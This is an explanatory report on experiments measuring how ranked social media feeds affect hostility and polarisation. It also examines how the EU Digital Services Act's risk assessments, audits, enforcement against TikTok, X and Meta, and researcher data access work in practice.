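Hostile posts may appear often because people want to see them, or because they react to them even when they don't want to see them. Smitha Milli and colleagues examined these explanations in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Participants rated posts from their own ranked and chronological Twitter feeds in a mixed order, and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one. The researchers did not assign anyone to a feed, so the results concern reactions to individual posts rather than the effects of using a feed for weeks.

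Overall, participants liked posts from the ranked feed slightly more than posts from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the ranked feed's political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those posts expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. After reading posts from the ranked feed, participants felt worse about the other party and slightly better about their own.

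Twitter's own A/B tests had found that ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. Both results can be true, because people may stop to read a post that annoys them and later say they would rather not have seen it. A company that looks only at engagement would count that extra time as a success.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten posts, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, mainly because it had fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own party. Hostility towards the other party stayed about the same, so a feed based on stated preferences could make the political content people see more one-sided.

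The researchers also tried breaking ties between equally wanted posts by favouring the non-hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. The test used a very small pool of posts, half of which X's algorithm had chosen for engagement. A platform could choose from many more posts, including civil ones from the other side.

### Why the experiments found different things

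The Meta experiment and the study of X both found that turning an algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, and neither found an effect on affective polarisation. The only experiment to find an effect of the platform's own ranking was the one on X that turned the algorithm on, which Meta's researchers did not try. Their null result therefore cannot rule out that Facebook's ranking has affected some people's politics. The result from X does not show that it has, because the two platforms promote different content.

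Results also depend on which outcome is measured. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this as one reason why only some of their measures moved. People may have felt the same way about a party for decades, but a criminal investigation is new to them, so a few weeks of posts could influence their view of it more. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), in which people were assigned to use X's ranked and chronological timelines for a week each, also found that behaviour and perceptions responded differently, which suggests that attitudes are harder to change.

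Piccardi's experiment did change how people felt about the other party, perhaps because it targeted the posts most likely to affect those feelings. It also measured them the next day. The confidence intervals start close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller than three years' worth of polarisation. A larger experiment with a follow-up survey some months later would help show whether targeted changes have a lasting effect.

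Gauthier and colleagues also point to experiments that paid people to leave Facebook. Leaving removes both the ranking and the accounts people follow, so their explanation predicts a larger effect. Allcott and colleagues found that four weeks without Facebook in 2018 reduced a broad index of political polarisation by 0.16 standard deviations. However, much of this reduction came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. The effects on affective polarisation were not significant, so this experiment gives only limited support to the explanation.

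### Effects beyond the participants

Like a company's own A/B tests, these experiments miss any effect of ranking that reaches both groups equally, which is an extreme case of interference. Suppose ranking encourages publishers to write posts that make all readers 5 degrees colder towards the other party, and using the ranked feed makes people 1 degree colder still. An experiment would find an effect of only 1 degree, but ending ranking for everyone could make people 6 degrees warmer once publishers had changed their habits.

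An individual-level experiment can also overstate the effect of a platform-wide change. If X demoted hostile posts for all its users, some authors would probably become more civil, but others might learn to express hostility in ways that the language model missed. Authors had no reason to do either when the extension demoted hostile posts for only a few hundred people.

X also influences people who don't use it. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that journalists and politicians bring topics from X into the news and parliamentary debates. About 21% of American adults use the platform, but the rest may hear about what its algorithm promotes. Surveying X users' opinions cannot measure this effect.

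Some changes appear only in the pattern of connections between people. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates how a political debate would change under a chronological feed. In the analysis, people engaged less on average but spread their attention more evenly among the accounts they already followed. This made the debate as a whole less segregated, although Gauthier and colleagues had found no significant change in individuals' affective polarisation.

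Suppose, for example, that 100 people on the left and 100 on the right each follow one account from their own side and one centrist account that both sides share. Everyone gives the partisan account 90% of their attention with a ranked feed and 50% with a chronological one. Switching to the chronological feed raises the share of attention that the two sides have in common from 10% to 50%, but people may feel no warmer towards the other party. The published estimate relies on a similar simplification, that people with a chronological feed see only accounts they had already reposted.

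A company could randomise regions or countries instead of individuals to capture effects on publishers and whole populations. Everyone in a region would then have the same ranking system, and local newspapers and politicians would have time to adapt to it. But even a worldwide platform has few countries to compare, and an election or a war in one of them could easily outweigh the effect of the feed. Posts also cross borders, so a newspaper with readers in several countries would still respond to the ranking system that most of its readers use.

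## Audits and data access required by law

Researchers who study a platform from outside usually depend on volunteers or on the company's permission. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines to examine their own effects on society and let others check the work. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X are covered. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission, which enforces these rules, added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026. ChatGPT counts as a search engine because the Act has no category for chatbots.

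The duties that matter most for measuring social effects are:

- Risk assessment (Article 34): every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact, the company must assess "systemic risks". These cover illegal content, fundamental rights, civic debate and elections, and public health, including the wellbeing of minors. The company must consider how its recommender contributes to them. Article 35 then requires it to take effective measures against the risks.
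- Independent audit (Article 37): every year, an outside firm that the company chooses and pays must check whether it has met its obligations.
- Data access (Article 40): the company must give researchers data for studying these risks.

The Act does not set a unit of measurement or a threshold for any of the risks, so companies largely decide what to count.

### One risk, from assessment to enforcement

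A rabbit hole is a run of similar videos that a recommender shows someone because they watched others like them. Each video may be harmless, but dozens about sadness or body image could make a vulnerable teenager feel worse. TikTok calls this risk "Concentrated Content". *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the company dealt with it in its 2025 assessment.

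TikTok acknowledged that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing can harm wellbeing even when every video follows TikTok's rules. It grouped this risk with others, including extended use and social comparison, and gave the whole group a single set of ratings. Severity was Medium-High and probability was Likely, for an overall risk of Medium-High before safeguards and Medium after them. Readers can't tell from these ratings whether narrowed recommendations are a bigger problem than extended use, or whether they affect teenagers more than adults.

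TikTok's main safeguard is dispersion, meaning the recommender avoids showing a series of similar videos on certain themes. The company did not publish how much repetition it allows. As evidence for the Medium rating, it cited the videos it had removed after users reported them. According to Chapman and Steinberg's *Measuring Risk* (2026), these included 20,766 videos that broke its policy on suicide and self-harm from July 2024 to March 2025. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so the number of removals cannot show whether dispersion works, as Isola points out.

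The assessment also reports that 2,619,937 users in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords. That is less than 6% of TikTok's users there, since a platform needs at least 45 million EU users to be on the list. The figure doesn't measure how filtering changed users' feeds.

TikTok could have measured exposure directly, for example by introducing dispersion for a random half of 200,000 teenagers. If 5,000 of the teenagers without dispersion had seen ten or more videos about sadness in one sitting during the following week, compared with 2,000 of those with it, dispersion would have reduced the number of teenagers with such a session by 60%. But 2% of the teenagers with dispersion would still have had one.

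The accounting firm KPMG audited TikTok in the first round. It gave no opinion on whether TikTok had met its duties to assess and reduce risks, because the Commission was already investigating the company. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, explains that an industry group to which KPMG belongs recommends this approach, arguing that the Commission may have important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. As a result, the public gets no independent opinion on the companies that the regulator is most worried about.

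On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had neither assessed rabbit holes properly nor done enough to prevent them. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* gives no figure for how many people rabbit holes affect. Officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

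TikTok can review the evidence and contest the finding before the Commission decides whether to fine the company up to 6% of its global annual revenue. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission had made a similar finding in February about features such as infinite scroll, and that TikTok called that finding "categorically false and entirely meritless".

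### What published assessments count

Chapman and Steinberg found that assessments from the first two years focused on harmful content and users' behaviour, and included no metrics for whether safeguards worked. Meta's 2025 assessment of Facebook, for example, sorts risks into 22 "problem areas" that match how the company's teams are organised, which makes it hard to connect a risk to a feature such as ranking.

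Civil society groups have raised similar objections. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found that companies made no substantive progress in the second round in dealing with risks to elections and civic debate. Liberties and EPD's analysis of the first round had noted that Meta's assessments of Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the two platforms have different users and content. ECNL (2026) found that TikTok also rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as Medium but did not publish the assessment behind the rating.

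These critics discuss ratings, counts of removed videos and counts of people who used a tool. None of these figures measures differences in what groups were shown. A platform could publish the share of each age group's feed about a sensitive topic, or an index of information segregation, but the Act doesn't specifically require either.

Officials have been more positive. Their first report on systemic risks described platforms' safeguards as effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*, and highlighted automated detection of illegal activity and better screening of content for minors. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) responds that regulators need to examine companies' assessments more critically and use independent research. This seems right, since regulators have little basis for calling a safeguard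 effective when the assessment doesn't measure its effect.

### What auditors check

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Solarova also led the test-account audit of adverts shown to teenagers on TikTok.

The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits. They could inspect documents and settings, watch staff carry out a procedure, interview managers, ask third parties for confirmation, or repeat a procedure themselves. These methods suit systems that rarely change. If an auditor confirms today that a company's software requires two signatures on large payments, the software will probably still require them next month. But a recommender keeps retraining on new data, so a setting that changes someone's feed today may have less effect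 next month.

The auditors also checked the same duties in different ways:

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the recommender works | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option was available and easy to find | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Identify minors | Reported "reasonable accuracy" but gave no figures | Relied on the age that users stated | Gave no opinion because of the Commission's investigation |
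| Avoid using sensitive data to target adverts | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility for their data | Tested whether banned keywords blocked an advert |

The auditors of Facebook and Instagram could have reached a positive conclusion about a setting that would have failed YouTube's test, because an option can be easy to find and still do nothing. Blocking keywords doesn't rule out targeting based on sensitive traits either, because a model can infer someone's health or politics from their behaviour.

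Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok's auditors reached negative conclusions where they admitted they lacked evidence, while YouTube's reached positive ones for claims without published statistics. A negative conclusion may therefore reflect a more candid auditor rather than a worse platform. But the researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential versions may describe more thorough tests.

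One proposal is to add audits with simulated users. In an example, accounts posing as people aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25, with the same interests, use a platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The auditor counts the adverts that match each account's interests. If the accounts posing as minors do not receive significantly fewer of these adverts than those posing as adults, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

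Under this rule, an audit could find a violation on a platform that profiles nobody. Suppose 20% of all adverts are about beauty, and the platform shows them at random. Accounts interested in beauty would see 20% beauty adverts whatever their age, so the audit would find a violation. Solarova's TikTok audit avoided this problem by comparing accounts in the same age group that had different interests. The rule also makes a small audit more likely to find a violation, because with few accounts even a real difference between minors and adults may not be statistically significant.

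Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users are often unrealistic and that other researchers have had trouble repeating audits that rely on them. They recommend using these audits alongside ordinary ones, which can also check matters such as security and governance.

### The auditors' case, and X's change of auditor

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives a more favourable account, though KPMG has an interest as an auditor. It reviewed 23 reports from the second round and found that, for recommenders, auditors always did some substantive testing, which means examining records or results directly, rather than only checking that companies had the right procedures. Negative opinions on the rules about recommender transparency and user choice fell from between 13% and 25% the year before to zero. Most platforms now offer a feed that doesn't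 use profiling, though many still don't explain clearly how they weight different factors.

The duties to assess and reduce risks had weaker results:

| Opinion | Identifying and assessing risks | Reducing risks |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 32% | 30% |
| Positive with comments | 45% | 43% |
| Negative | 5% | 9% |
| Unable to conclude | 18% | 17% |

KPMG attributes the many comments partly to how broad and subjective these duties are, and thinks more guidance is needed. This is a fair defence of the auditors, because they cannot easily test whether a safeguard works if neither the law nor the company has defined success.

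Across all duties, positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These percentages leave out cases where auditors gave no opinion, so they could improve even if no platform complied better. Suppose auditors give 72 positive opinions, 17 positive with comments and 11 negative. The next year, they give no opinion in five of the cases that were negative and change nothing else. Positive opinions rise to 72 / 95 = 76% and negative ones fall to 6 / 95 = 6%.

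X is an example. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave an opinion despite the Commission's investigation, and it was negative. According to Albert, FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommender. FTI also objected that X treated limiting the reach of borderline posts only as a safeguard, although leaving those posts up could also create risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired BDO, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

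The Act allows companies to change auditors, and some other EU rules require them to do so to protect auditors' independence. But the second report omitted FTI's criticisms even though X had not acted on them. In KPMG's analysis, the remaining opinions on X's individual duties were all positive or positive with comments.

### Decisions by the Commission

By January 2026 the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information, most often about systemic risks, and 15 had led to investigations, according to KPMG. Its main actions on feeds and transparency are:

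- X: in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, including those on its public library of adverts and researchers' access to public data. It was still investigating how X handled systemic risks.
- TikTok: the company has faced preliminary findings on researchers' access, addictive design, the protection of minors and rabbit holes. It resolved a case about its advert library by agreeing to show adverts in full and update the library faster, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*.
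- Meta: in October 2025 the Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta, like TikTok, had made public data too hard for researchers to get. Meta's November 2026 commitments concern reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions, not ranking, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

*EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026) reports that fines under the Act had reached €870 million by December 2026, 86% of it from the shopping platforms AliExpress and Temu. X's fine accounts for the rest, and the Commission has not yet fined any company for the effects of a social media feed.

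The Commission has its own technical staff at the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in 2023. The centre inspects and tests algorithms for investigations, advises on access to data and studies platforms' long-term effects. It could measure exposure without relying on metrics chosen by the company. But tests for an investigation help outside researchers only if the Commission publishes the methods and results.

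### Researchers' access to data

Outside researchers need legal access partly because companies have withdrawn voluntary access. Twitter ended its free research service in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) argues that losing such access makes it harder to tell whether new protections for children work.

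Under Article 40, researchers can apply directly to a platform for public data, such as posts. For data that the platform keeps private, they must apply to a national regulator, under detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that handles most of the large platforms, sets out the conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. They must show that they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU, and they must publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it requests the data from the platform for them.

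By mid-September 2026, regulators had not approved any application for private data, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (summarised in Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). Many applications under Article 40 of the Act had failed or were still under review, and only a few researchers had succeeded. The platforms argued that their data was sensitive and that researchers might handle it carelessly. This concern has some basis because researchers have identified people in supposedly anonymous records before. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell such data to customers.

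Researchers also have to guess what to request. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller described these as highly superficial. The Act doesn't define "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies exploit this by interpreting the word narrowly, as predefined sets of aggregated and anonymised numbers. Such a dataset might contain the average number of videos about sadness per user but not the order in which anyone saw them, so a researcher could not use it to find rabbit holes.

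KPMG found no negative audit opinions on data access in the second round. But no researcher had requested private data during the audit period, so the opinions on such requests covered companies' preparations rather than whether anyone could get the data.

### Internal measurements from American lawsuits

In the United States, plaintiffs can obtain internal documents from the companies they sue. States, school districts and families have done so in lawsuits alleging that social media harms minors. Chapman and Steinberg compared these documents with the EU assessments and found that the internal documents contained far more detailed measurements.

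In one TikTok analysis, users whom the company predicted to be under 15 spent an average of 1.74 hours a day on the app, compared with 1.24 hours for those aged 18 to 24. Another document shows that the 10% of 13- to 17-year-olds who used the app most spent more than four hours a day on it. TikTok also found that 19% of users aged 13 to 15 were active between midnight and 5 a.m.

TikTok's EU assessment lists tools for managing screen time but gives few details of their effects. The American documents include an A/B test in which the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. They also show that managers would accept a fall in use of no more than 5% among groups such as minors and excessive users, which is 12 minutes for someone who spends four hours a day on the app. Staff at Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder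 to take a break.

Some of the counts are doubtful. Chapman and Steinberg report that 10 million users, presumably American minors, spent more than six hours a day on TikTok, which the company labelled the 99th percentile. If 10 million people are 1% of users, TikTok has a billion users, so the figure probably covers the whole world. Another document gives nearly 9 million American minors as 13% of the total, which would imply almost 70 million American minors on TikTok, close to the country's entire population under 18.

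The plaintiffs chose many of the documents, some are several years old, and the companies have not had a full chance to respond. Time on an app is also not the same as harm. But outsiders could not have obtained the A/B results or the 5% limit from test accounts or donated data. The Meta advertising settlement, which also came from American legal action, set numerical targets, and the two sides first had to agree on a definition of disparity.

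The documents contain much less information about what TikTok's recommender showed people. The EU process has not filled this gap, although FTI did discover that X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but failed to produce it, which outsiders could not have discovered. A vetted researcher could now ask TikTok for its own tests of dispersion, along with the sequence of videos each user saw. If TikTok never ran such tests, Article 40 would not let the researcher run them, because it grants access only to data that a platform already holds.
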